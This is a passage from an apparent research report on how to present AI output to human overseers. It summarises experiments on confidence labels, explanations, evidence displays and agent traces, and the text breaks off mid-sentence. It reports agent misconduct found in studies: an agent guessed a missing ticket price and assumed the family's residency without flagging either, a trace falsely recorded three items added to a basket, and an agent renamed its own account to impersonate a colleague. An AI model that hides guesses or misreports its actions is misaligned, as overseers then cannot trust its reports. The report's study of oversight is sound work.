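| Categories | Untrained individuals | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, as when a report only "judges" something to be true | 15.0% | 31.4% | 562% |
| Three, such as low, moderate and high confidence | 5.9% | 11.8% | 236% |
| Seven equal bins | 0.5% | 1.9% | 40.4% |
| Seven unequal bins, as in US intelligence guidelines | 0.5% | 0.7% | 6.1% |

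Superforecasters are the 2% who did best in each year. Their losses look very large partly because their scores were so good that even a modest increase in them is a large percentage. Their median losses were much smaller, at 142% for two categories and 55% for three. Unequal bins work better for superforecasters because these bins are narrow near 0% and 100%, where superforecasters make distinctions that matter.

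Coarse categories can help an overconfident forecaster, because rounding moves extreme forecasts toward the middle. When the researchers used seven equal bins, the median score of the group's most extreme forecasts improved by 0.5%. Critics in the LessWrong discussion *precision of sets of forecasts* object to measuring precision by rounding because it also improves the scores of forecasters who do worse than chance. They add that in small data sets the result changes erratically with the number of bins. This is less of a concern with nearly 900,000 forecasts.

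The forecasters gave only numbers, and nobody read the rounded forecasts, so the losses measure only the information removed by rounding into categories. The losses are calculated as if readers took "high confidence" to mean exactly 83.3%. Given how people read "very likely", real readers would probably lose more information.

On the other hand, the Brier score counts every distinction, whether or not it would change a decision. The approver in the production-data example would decide just as well with two categories divided at 9%. Seven equal bins would be finer but worse, because the lowest runs from 0% to 14% and combines actions she should approve with actions she should block. A designer who uses coarse labels should therefore put the boundaries where the action changes. If overseers have different thresholds, or if the consequences of mistakes may change, the screen should also show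 the number beside the label.

### Readers who struggle with numbers

All these formats depend on the reader's numeracy, the ability to understand and use numbers. Researchers usually measure it with short word problems. An easy one is to work out how many of 1,000 people will get a disease if the chance is 10%. A harder one, from the Berlin Numeracy Test, is to work out how many times, on average, a five-sided die will show an odd number in 50 throws (30). Questionnaires in which people rate their own ability are quicker but less reliable, and in the link-checking experiment people who claimed more experience with data were less numerate.

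The OECD's 2023 Survey of Adult Skills tested adults aged 16 to 65 in 31 countries and economies. On average, about a quarter scored at or below the lowest level of numeracy. Adults at that level can do simple sums with whole numbers or money, but may struggle with a problem that takes several steps, such as a proportion. Only about one in seven reached the top two levels. People who oversee AI systems at work are probably more numerate than the average adult, but they may still struggle with probabilities, since the physicians, who were highly educated, got only 10% of the probability problems right.

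Ellen Peters, a psychologist who studies numeracy, has run several experiments on how to help less numerate readers. In one from 2006, she and her colleagues asked people to rate students' exam results, described as either the percentage of correct answers or the percentage of incorrect ones. The wording influenced less numerate people more. More numerate people could presumably convert 74% correct into 26% incorrect without effort. But in the disease problem, accountants were as susceptible to wording as students, so numeracy does not protect people from every framing effect.

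In 2007, Peters and colleagues had people choose between hospitals. Participants understood the information better, and chose the better hospital more often, when they saw only the quality measures, without less relevant facts. It also helped to present figures so that a higher number meant better care, such as nurses per patient instead of patients per nurse. Less numerate participants benefited most from these changes.

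Later experiments, published in 2009, kept the figures but added labels such as "poor", "fair", "good" and "excellent". People then gave more weight to the quality of care when judging health plans and hospitals. Without labels, less numerate people relied more on their mood, which had nothing to do with the options. These experiments are better evidence for labels than the Information Tracer experiment, because that one gave one group more to read.

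The labels worked because they were accurate. Less numerate readers benefit most from labels, but they are probably also the least able to notice a wrong one. Keeping the number next to the label at least lets a colleague check the label.

Experience and numeracy affect how much people gain from better formats. *Improving Bayesian Reasoning*, an editorial introducing a collection of studies, reports that natural frequencies helped inexperienced business students more than experienced managers, and that grids of icons helped patients with low numeracy most. A company could test its overseers and tailor the display to each, but then two colleagues discussing an incident might be looking at different displays. A single format that the least numerate can use is simpler, provided it leaves out nothing the others need.

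Training may be a good alternative. Hoffrage and Gigerenzer describe a computer course that taught one group of students to turn probabilities into natural frequencies and another to use Bayes' rule. Five weeks later, the median student in the first group solved 90% of the problems, compared with 15% in the second. Training can help writers too. In Friedman and colleagues' data, forecasters with an hour's training in probability could make finer distinctions, while numeracy and education made no detectable difference. Organisations therefore have little reason to excuse less mathematical analysts from giving a number.

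### How sure is the AI?

Many AI systems show how confident they are in an answer, as a percentage, a label or a phrase such as "I'm not sure". This is meant to let people check the doubtful answers and accept the rest. It can work only if the confidence is calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the answers marked 90% are right, but language models are often overconfident.

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested how finely an assistant should divide its uncertainty. They asked 192 people eight hard medical questions, each with a language model's answer, half of which were wrong. Participants could follow links or search the web before deciding. One group saw no uncertainty, and the others saw it in one of three forms:

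- one score for the whole answer
- a score for each step, in a diagram of the arguments for and against the answer
- a red background behind each uncertain word, darker for greater uncertainty

| Uncertainty shown | Agreed with the AI | Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 4.25 | 65.7% |
| Whole answer | 65.7% | 4.09 | 61.7% |
| Each step | 66.9% | 3.96 | 64.6% |
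| Each word | 73.0% | 4.16 | 64.8% |

None of the displays made people significantly more accurate. Coloured words made them agree with the AI more often, by about the same amount whether it was right (from 83% to 89%) or wrong (from 52% to 57%). So the most detailed display made people rely on the AI more, but not more appropriately. One possible reason is that the colours showed how predictable each word was to the model. A word can be unpredictable just because the model might have used a synonym, and a false statement can consist entirely of predictable words.

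People who saw scores for each step also clicked on links for only 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group that saw no uncertainty, and they searched the web less. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram let people judge the answer's reliability without looking elsewhere. If so, they were using the AI's own information to judge it. They were no less accurate, but they were also no faster.

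The three displays also looked different and used different methods to calculate uncertainty, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of detail. The researchers chose this design because each level of detail normally comes with its own method. They didn't select answers for which the scores were accurate, so a better calibrated model might have produced better results.

An AI's high certainty can also make people more confident than they should be. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which about 200 people received advice from an AI and rated their confidence in their decisions. The AI's certainty explained 12% of the variation in confidence left over after accounting for other factors, compared with 3% for whether the AI was right. Both differences were small in absolute terms, with certain and uncertain advice separated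 by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. Explaining the AI's uncertainty or its verdict did not change how confident people were.

Hedging phrases are no more dependable than numbers. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) cites an earlier study in which "I'm not sure, but..." made people less likely to rely on wrong answers, while the impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but..." worked less well. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) describes research in which hedging made people accept fewer answers without making them more accurate. We would expect that result if people simply became more suspicious of everything, as an overseer might, and rejected right answers along with wrong ones. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) also warns that percentages, though precise, can be hard to interpret and act on.

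Even accurate confidence scores may not help if the AI is unsure about the same cases that people find hard. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* gives this as the reason decisions did not improve in an experiment by Zhang and colleagues. An overseer who learns that an answer is doubtful needs a way to find a better one, such as another source, a test or a colleague.

According to the same review of earlier work, a study by Rechkemmer and Yin found that whether people accepted an AI's answers depended more on the accuracy they observed than on its stated confidence. This suggests showing the AI's record instead of its stated confidence, for example "Of the last 200 answers marked 90%, 164 were right". A reader would see that 90% has meant 82% in practice. The studies above did not test such a display, and someone would have to keep checking a sample of the answers, including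 those marked with high confidence.

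## Is a score enough, or do reviewers need reasons and evidence?

To judge whether the AI is wrong in a particular case, a reviewer needs information about that case, such as the original file, the AI's reasons or evidence from elsewhere. A record of the AI's past mistakes isn't enough. Two public authorities gave their staff risk scores without reasons, and one fared much better than the other.

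### Two scores without reasons

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff on a child-welfare hotline decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect the county should investigate. In August 2016, the county gave them a tool that turns its records about a family into a risk score from 1 to 20. The tool doesn't explain its scores, but staff have the information from the call and can look up the family's records. If the predicted risk that a child will have to leave home is high enough, the tool labels the call a "mandatory screen-in", and staff need a supervisor's approval to dismiss it.

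The tool sometimes showed the wrong score, because database queries had returned zeros for some of its inputs. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with what staff saw and did up to the end of 2017. Most scores had been right or nearly right. When they were wrong, staff often decided as if they knew better:

- Among calls that showed a score of 11 to 15, staff chose to investigate almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, and about 30% of the others.
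- Among calls that deserved the mandatory label, staff investigated about the same share whatever score they saw, even when it was more than 12 points too low.
- Staff dismissed 34% of all calls with the mandatory label, and 43% of those that had the label by mistake.

Staff followed 57% of the mistaken labels. Some of those decisions may have been right, because staff have to weigh more than the score. They were better at compensating for scores that were too low than for those that were too high, except at the top of the scale.

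The investigations' results suggest that staff had good reasons to depart from the score. Among investigated calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, more than half of those that should have scored higher led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others. Staff did not simply ignore the tool, either. They investigated 58% of the highest-risk calls before it was introduced and 71% afterwards.

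But the scores were wrong by accident, and no group of staff worked from the score alone for comparison. Calls with wrong scores may also have differed from other calls in ways that staff would have noticed anyway. So the study can't measure how much the files helped. De-Arteaga and colleagues believe they were a key factor, since the records still held the correct family history when the tool miscalculated it. Staff had also learned to do the job without a score, and people hired later might not read the records as well. Showing staff the tool's inputs might have helped them discover the fault, or might have discouraged them from opening the records at all.

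Dutch authorities used an algorithm to flag people who might be claiming childcare benefits fraudulently. According to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021), a civil servant had to review each flagged person by hand but got no information about why the score was high. The algorithm flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch nationals. *Amnesty International calls to ban discriminatory algorithms in its report Xenophobic Machines*, an article from the European digital rights network EDRi, adds that people who asked what they had done wrong got no answer, partly because the civil servants did not know either.

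Amnesty International's account shows what the reviewers lacked, but not how many false accusations they would have stopped if they had known the reasons. A reviewer who saw that nationality had raised a score might have objected or accepted it, since Amnesty argues that the algorithm reinforced a bias the institution already had. Reasons would at least have given families something to dispute.

The Allegheny staff did not see reasons either, so the lack of reasons can't fully explain the Dutch failure. A more important difference may be that a hotline worker has a specific allegation to assess and can do so without the score, whereas a Dutch reviewer was given a case the algorithm had flagged, with no indication of what to look for. But the two systems also differed in their staff, their rules and the quality of their algorithms, so only experiments can isolate the effect of what reviewers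 see.

### When do explanations help people catch mistakes?

The argument for explanations is that reviewers who see bad reasoning will reject the answer based on it. Early experiments provided little evidence for this. In 2021, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues published a series of experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a statistical model. Only some could see how the model calculated its estimates. People who saw how a simple model worked were better at predicting its estimates. But seeing the calculations made people worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much to take in.

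The same year, Gagan Bansal and colleagues tested explanations on tasks that people and the AI did about equally well. This matters because when the AI is much better than people, an explanation can improve their results just by persuading them to agree with the AI. They found that explanations made people accept more of the AI's answers, whether they were right or wrong. Even explanations written by people had this effect.

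In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) replied that checking the explanations in these experiments was about as hard as doing the task. For example, reading an explanation of the answer to a comprehension question takes about as much effort as reading the passage. They argued that people who accept an AI's answer without checking it are weighing the effort of checking against the benefit of being right, so an explanation should reduce mistakes only if it makes checking easier.

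They tested this with mazes, in which participants had to find the one true exit out of four. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. In the first experiment, half of the 340 participants saw only the suggestion, while the other half also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall, so participants could find the mistake by following the line, which is much easier than solving a large maze.

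The highlighted route made no difference in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 squares, although the researchers had expected it to help in the larger of these. In mazes of 50 by 50, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong answers. Later experiments varied how hard the explanations were to check, for instance by describing the route in words ("left, up, right, up"). People accepted fewer wrong answers when explanations were easier to check and when correct answers earned them more money. The words give as much detail as the highlighted line, but a reader has to trace them onto the maze to see whether the route crosses a wall.

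If a check always reveals a mistake, it is worth making when

effort of checking < chance that the AI is wrong × cost of a mistake.

If the reviewer loses 10 points for a mistake and the AI is wrong 20% of the time, as in the mazes, she should spend up to 2 points of effort on each check. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, she should spend no more than 0.1. A reviewer of a fairly reliable system therefore needs checks that take much less effort, or she has to care much more about each mistake. A mistake may also hurt her far less than it hurts the customers whose records she is checking, in which case she will check less than they would want.

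Another approach is to make people think harder. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier study that tried this, for example by making people wait before they saw the AI's explanation. Participants accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers but also fewer of its right ones, so they gained nothing overall.

The maze experiments were a favourable test because every wrong answer had a visible flaw. But in the database example, the explanation "Merged because surname and address match" is equally true whether the agent has merged two copies of one customer's record or the separate records of a husband and wife.

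### Longer and more persuasive text

Language models can write a fluent explanation of any length for almost any answer. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, 2024) tested how the length of an explanation affects readers. In the main comparison, 179 people saw answers from language models and estimated how likely each was to be right. Some answers came with only a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure", others with a short explanation (typically 24 to 34 words) and others with a long one (64 to 115 words).

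People were more confident in an answer when its explanation was longer, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They rated a random right answer above a random wrong one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with none, compared with 50% for guessing. The difference is probably noise, since the data were about four times more likely if length had no effect than if it had one.

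The models had useful information that their explanations did not convey. In another experiment by the same team, 122 people who read the models' normal explanations scored about 59% to 60% on this measure, while the models' internal probabilities scored 75% to 78%. According to a simulation based on the data, matching the explanations' wording to those probabilities would have helped people recognise doubtful answers, but the matched wording did not make people's own answers more accurate.

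These participants had little chance to check anything. Most had no specialist knowledge of the subjects, and those who saw trivia questions were told not to look up the answers. The experiment therefore shows how people react to length when they can judge only from the text. An overseer may be in the same position if she can see an agent's reasoning but has no way to test it.

A smaller experiment seems to favour medium-length answers. Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, asked 24 professionals to judge an AI's answers to 15 reasoning questions. Seven answers contained a planted error, a final yes or no that contradicted the reasoning above it. The researchers estimated that people caught 54% of these errors in medium-length answers, 25% in short ones and 31% in long ones.

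But the estimates are very uncertain, with 95% intervals of 36% to 71% for medium answers and 13% to 42% for short ones. Each question also had an answer of only one length, so the seven errors were split among the lengths, with two or three in each on average, and those in medium answers may just have been easier to spot. In the much larger hiring experiment, the length of the reasoning made no difference to how often people agreed with the AI. The notable result of the smaller study is how often people missed a contradiction in plain view.

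Persuasive wording doesn't seem to help either. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people predicted either whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw the AI's prediction and a table of facts about the person. Three-quarters also saw an explanation in neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive language.

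None of the explanations significantly changed accuracy (F(3,312) = 0.91, p = 0.44). People followed the AI more often with a neutral explanation than with none (p = 0.03), and the increase seems to have been at least as large when the AI was wrong as when it was right. The most extreme wording did not increase agreement further, but it slowed people down. All the explanations drew on facts already in the table, so people got an argument for one answer but no new information to check it against.

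### More detail about the AI's verdict

A system can also show the separate judgments behind its overall verdict. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, tested this with 240 people who judged whether used-car prices were reasonable. An AI gave an overall verdict on each of 16 cars and was right 75% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's separate verdicts, one based on the photographs and one on the technical specifications. Some of those who saw the separate verdicts, and some of those who didn't, were also given written explanations.

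| Added to the overall verdict | Right verdicts accepted | Wrong verdicts accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Separate verdicts from photographs and specifications | 69.8% to 74.7% | 58.1% to 64.2% |
| Written explanations | 69.9% to 74.6% | 60.0% to 62.3% |

The separate verdicts made people accept more right advice and more wrong advice. People's overall accuracy rose by about two percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Explanations raised it by about three points, which was barely significant in the planned one-sided test (p = 0.025). Again, people showed no sign of getting better at telling right advice from wrong.

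Participants trusted the AI more when the two separate verdicts agreed. When the verdicts disagreed, participants behaved as if they had not seen them. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was equally accurate in both situations, so agreement was no reason to trust it more. Outside the experiment, agreement between two sources is often evidence that they are right, so participants may have been following a habit that is usually sensible. But it would be a bad habit for a reviewer who treats two judgments from the same model as independent evidence.

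People who saw only the overall verdict were right 61.8% of the time, and those who also saw both kinds of extra detail were right 66.9% of the time. Someone who accepted every verdict would have been right 75% of the time. When an AI is usually right, almost anything that makes people agree with it more will raise their accuracy without making them better overseers.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, found the same pattern on questions where the AI's confidence was low. What they call top-2 assistance raised people's accuracy on these questions from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's own 37.7%. But people gained mainly by adopting right suggestions, not by correcting wrong ones. Across all questions, people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9%.

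### An exception in verbal reasoning

Explanations sometimes help people catch mistakes. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared visual puzzles, in which people choose the missing piece of a pattern, with logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test.

In the first experiment, 27 people answered each visual puzzle alone, then saw the AI's answer, then its explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence barely changed after the answer but rose after the explanation. In a second experiment with 100 people, adding explanations, heat maps or probabilities to the answer also produced no significant gain.

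The LSAT questions gave a very different result. Each of the four groups had 20 people, and the AI was right on 60% of the questions:

| Shown with the AI's answer | Accepted right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| A probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| An expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
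| The AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

People who saw the AI's own explanation accepted more right answers and corrected more wrong ones, which is what oversight needs, and they were the only group to do better than the AI alone. The argument of Vasconcelos and colleagues may explain why. A reader can compare a verbal argument with the question on the screen, but to check a verbal description of a visual pattern, she has to solve much of the puzzle herself.

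That doesn't explain why the expert's explanations did so much worse than the AI's. The expert's may have been harder to follow, since participants found the AI's clearer. The groups were small and there were only four wrong answers per person, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. Even with the best explanations, people left more than half of the AI's mistakes uncorrected.

### Evidence without a verdict

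A designer can also show reviewers only the evidence the AI found and leave out its conclusion. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind on a real oversight task, checking whether sentences written by the company's Gemini models were true. They built an AI that searches the web, selects quotations, reasons about them and gives a verdict with a confidence level.

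On all 1,918 sentences, the AI was right 87.7% of the time and individual people were right 75.1% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time and people did better. A company could therefore accept the AI's verdicts when its confidence is high and send the rest to people. To learn what those people should see, the researchers tested nine forms of help, with an average of 72 people in each group.

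Search results with selected quotations were the only form of help that significantly improved accuracy on the 280 sentences. When the AI's hidden verdict was right, people who saw this evidence were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people who worked alone. When the verdict was wrong, the figures were 64.0% and 61.5%, not a significant difference.

People who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did even better when the AI was right, at 86%. But when it was wrong, they did significantly worse than people who worked alone, which cancelled out much of the benefit. Search results without the selected quotations had almost no effect. So people seemed to benefit from having the AI find the relevant passages, as long as it left the conclusion to them.

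The statistical case for showing evidence alone is moderate. If the nine comparisons were independent, chance would produce at least one result this strong (p = 0.023) nearly a fifth of the time. A follow-up with 264 people gave similar accuracy, though some of them had already practised. When the researchers used these people's majority view on the doubtful sentences and the AI's verdict on the others, accuracy was 91.3%, compared with 89.3% for the same method with people who had no help.

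The benefit disappeared with practice. In a later round, people working alone were right on 82.7% of the full set, up from 75.1%. Evidence no longer helped reviewers on the doubtful sentences (p = 0.65), and the full display of reasoning, verdict and confidence reduced their odds of a correct rating by about 27%. Assistance that helps new reviewers can therefore make experienced reviewers less accurate, especially on the cases that are hardest for the AI.

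### Will people look at the evidence?

Evidence is useful only to people who read it. In earlier studies, only 10% to 28% of people clicked on links to an AI's sources, according to Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*. They put the evidence in the same window as the AI's verdict, where people could open it with a click. Their 208 participants assessed eight claims, such as one about whether a wind turbine can ever repay the energy used to build it. For each claim they could use the AI's verdict or ask for more research. (*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reports the same experiment, so its results on certainty and confidence are not separate evidence.)

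Almost two-thirds of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. Explanations made people less thorough. Of those who saw only the verdict and the AI's certainty, 83% opened everything, compared with 55% to 57% of those who also saw a written explanation.

Yet people who saw explanations did not follow the AI significantly more often, whether it was right or wrong. Overall, participants followed 73% of its correct verdicts and 36% of its wrong ones. Some said that comparing the explanation with the evidence helped them spot errors in the AI's logic. When the evidence is one click away, an explanation may work as a summary that people can check rather than a substitute for checking.

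Caution was easy in the experiment because the AI was wrong half the time and participants lost nothing by asking for more research. A reviewer with 200 cases to finish by the evening has a much stronger reason to read only the explanation and skip the evidence. But putting the evidence in the same window takes little effort, and it probably matters more than how the explanation is worded.

Evidence can also persuade people for bad reasons. The researchers hid who published each document, and some participants used its style to guess how reliable it was. Some trusted a document more because it contained statistics, even though they couldn't tell where the figures came from.

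### What makes evidence checkable?

A text can help a reviewer find mistakes only if she would react to it differently when the answer is wrong. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time, and its explanations are convincing for 95% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones. If a reviewer accepts every answer with a convincing explanation, the share of right answers among those she accepts is

(0.8 × 0.95) / (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.9) ≈ 81%.

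After reading every explanation, the reviewer is hardly better off than if she had accepted every answer. Suppose she can instead check each answer against a source, and 95% of right answers pass but only 10% of wrong ones do. The share of passing answers that are right is then 97%. The fluency and detail of the text affect this share only if they change how often right or wrong answers pass.

In the database example, every wrong merge passes a check of surname and address, but most would fail a check of dates of birth. A reviewer could compare two dates in a second or so, so the check is worthwhile even when errors are fairly rare.

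Evidence can also mislead reviewers when the AI chooses it. Even if every quotation is genuine, the AI could quote only the passages that support its answer. The fact-checking system guaranteed that its quotations were word for word, but its designers still warned people that the evidence might be insufficient or irrelevant. For routine work, a designer can avoid this problem by deciding in advance which facts to show for every case, as with the dates of birth, and having ordinary software fetch them from the database. For unusual cases, the reviewer must be able to search the original records herself. The hotline staff in Allegheny County could do that, so they could still see a family's history when the tool had counted it as zero.

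## Does showing an agent's steps help people find its mistakes?

A reviewer who can search the original records still has to know where to look. The obvious place to start is the agent's trace, which shows how it got its answer. The fruit-fly team found the agent's shortcut only when it reviewed the agent's method. In experiments, though, better traces have been more reliable at helping people look things up than at helping them notice mistakes.

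### Reading the full trace

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three Microsoft Research studies of Magentic-UI, an interface for an agent that uses a web browser. The interface shows the agent's plan, a line of text for each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who had used agents before.

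In the first study, participants ran three tasks at the same time. They could correct the agent, take over the browser or try again. Some attempts ran out of time or hit technical problems. The others ended like this:

| Task | Completed attempts | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Add a Hawaiian pizza to an online order | 9 | 1 |
| List every tuna appetiser on a recipe site | 10 | 5 |
| Work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 12 | 10 |

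The aquarium task involved two adults, a five-year-old and a two-year-old visiting the Seattle Aquarium four times in a year. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the price of a youth ticket, so it guessed. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, whose residents pay a different price. Only two participants noticed this assumption, one because the agent raised it and the other because they happened to be watching at that moment.

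In the failed pizza order, the participant believed the trace, which incorrectly recorded that the agent had added three items when the basket contained two.

Participants found the trace wordy and repetitive. Many looked mainly at the final result, or opened the trace only if the result seemed odd. A total based on a guessed ticket price might not seem odd. One participant noticed that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website, but decided, "I'm just gonna trust it."

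Everyone in this study had the trace, so the study can't measure how much it helped. It does show that people can miss an error that changes the answer even when every step is on the screen.

### Three shorter displays

For the second study, the researchers made three summaries by hand and asked people to judge finished answers as correct, incorrect or impossible to confirm. The summaries were:

- a flowchart of the agent's main steps
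- a short text that justified the answer, with underlined phrases that opened the relevant screenshots
- a list of requirements and assumptions

A requirement is something that must be true for the answer to be right, such as "the ticket is for a Friday". A tick marked each requirement the agent had met. An assumption is a choice the agent made that affects the answer and was hard to foresee. Participants could also open the full trace.

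| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 7.1 minutes |
| Cited text | 52% | 83% | 4.9 minutes |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 9.0 minutes |

The list did best on wrong answers, but this is weak evidence because the percentages represent only 9, 12 and 15 correct judgments out of 23. If we treat those judgments as independent, the flowchart's true rate could be from about 22% to 59%, and the list's from about 45% to 81%.

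A bigger problem is that each display was tested with different tasks. Each display had only two wrong answers, so one unusually hard question could account for the whole difference. The scoring was also uneven, because the researchers accepted "insufficient information" for both wrong answers in the cited text display but for only one of the two in each of the other displays.

On average, people liked the list best and the full trace least, but the eight who also ranked the displays by how well each one supported checking put the full trace first. These preferences don't settle whether seeing an agent's steps helps people find its mistakes.

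### A sensible process with one bad step

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did." The process usually was reasonable, but the agent had carried out one step incorrectly, made a wrong assumption, or failed to find something.

The aquarium task is a good example. The answer is

savings = 4 × cost of one day's tickets − cost of the passes.

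If the agent guesses a youth price that is $5 too high, the savings come out $20 too high. Yet the agent has done what a careful person would do, which is to open a website, read the prices, multiply and subtract. A reader could catch the mistake only if the display had a line about the missing price. The wording below is invented, but the errors are real ones from the study:

| Display | What it might show | What the reader needs |
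|---|---|---|
| Full trace | "Youth price not listed, using an estimate", among dozens of other lines | The same line, near the answer |
| Flowchart | "Find ticket prices", then "Calculate savings" | A box between them: "No youth price found" |
| Cited text | A youth price in the same style as the other prices | "Estimated, no source" after that price |
| Requirements | A tick beside "Find a price for each person" | A question mark and "Youth price not found" |
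| Assumptions | Nothing about where the family lives | "Used prices for people from outside Washington State" |

The assumption about residency is the hardest to see in a list of steps, because the agent made it by leaving a box on the website unticked. Users also can't easily learn to expect it. For the Seattle Children's Museum, which lists all its prices on one page, the agent consistently assumed that the family did live in Washington. It seems to have chosen whichever option took fewer clicks.

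Some assumptions depend on what the user wants. The aquarium's prices vary by day, and one participant wanted the calculation to use the average price, another the highest price and a third weekend prices. Listing the assumption lets each of them decide, which showing the steps alone doesn't do. Participants in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) liked having an agent's work broken into steps, but often found the explanation beside each step insufficient. One complained that the agent hadn't explained why it chose one option over the others.

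Seeing the process can still help overseers. One participant in the second Magentic-UI study caught an error by noticing a missing step. The question was about hikes recommended by people with children, and the agent had no step for checking whether a reviewer had children. People also found the list of requirements disorienting on its own. They turned to the full trace eight times when they had the list, compared with four times for the flowchart and twice for the cited text.

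### Faster, more confident and no better at catching errors

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues therefore linked the list to the trace, so that clicking on a requirement or an assumption highlighted the matching text and screenshot. A green tick meant that the agent had met a requirement, a yellow question mark meant that it was unclear whether it had, and a red cross meant that the evidence contradicted it.

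Twelve new participants each judged eight finished answers, half of them wrong, with about five minutes per answer. They judged four with the ordinary trace and screenshots and four with the new interface. This time the researchers balanced the tasks between the two conditions.

| Measure | Ordinary trace | New interface | Effect size (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
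| Time taken when people found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence when people missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

The effect size is the difference measured in standard deviations, and researchers usually call 0.8 large. The intervals are very wide, and only the one for confidence excludes zero, though barely.

The small gain in accuracy is even less encouraging than it looks, because the published averages imply that people caught no more wrong answers with the new interface. They caught 13 of 24 (54%) with both it and the ordinary trace. The whole gain came from right answers, of which people wrongly rejected two (8%) with the ordinary trace and none with the new interface.

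More material also raised the confidence of Oskamp's psychologists without improving their judgment, but here the ticks may have made the problem worse. The researchers ticked a requirement whenever the agent claimed in its trace to have met it, even if this was false, so the green ticks could repeat the agent's own mistake. One participant distrusted the ticks for this reason, saying the system "just seems like it's 100% confident". Others checked the parts that were easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere.

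A real product would need software to write the lists, and that software could make mistakes that the researchers' handmade lists did not, such as missing an assumption or ticking the wrong box. Two participants already worried that a short list of assumptions meant something was missing.

However, the experiment may have understated the benefit. Participants could search the web, and many redid the task themselves, which would work equally well with either interface. Several said they wouldn't go to such trouble in everyday life. We can't tell from this study whether someone who only glances at the screen would gain more from a list of assumptions or be more easily reassured by the ticks.

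### How far back is the error?

Overseers who look only at the end of a trace will often miss the original error. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to read 95 failed runs by teams of agents and trace each failure to its origin. The median error occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between the error and its visible symptom was two-thirds of the run.

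In 72% of the failed runs, the trace contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. The full trace is worth keeping because it often contains the information an overseer needs. But these figures come from a reader who knew that every run had failed. An overseer doesn't know whether a run has failed, and successful runs may contain just as many lines that look suspicious in hindsight.

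Wang and colleagues also describe a run in which an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some files were. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. An overseer who checked in halfway would have seen an agent waiting for a colleague's reply, which is normal.

### Why more checking doesn't always help

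Participants in the Magentic-UI studies mostly read. People who oversee coding agents can also run the code, so they might do better. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 36 people who knew at least basic Python.

Each participant had a coding agent write six short functions. Two were correct. Two had a visible defect, meaning they failed an automatic check and came with a comment pointing out the problem. The other two had a silent defect, meaning they passed the check but broke one of the written requirements. Participants were told in the instructions that the check covered only basic functions.

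Participants readily found the visible defects, which was almost guaranteed because they couldn't move on until the check passed. But they found and fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects (39%). After 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

They had not been idle. In most cases they went beyond the automatic check, and then went wrong somewhere along the way:

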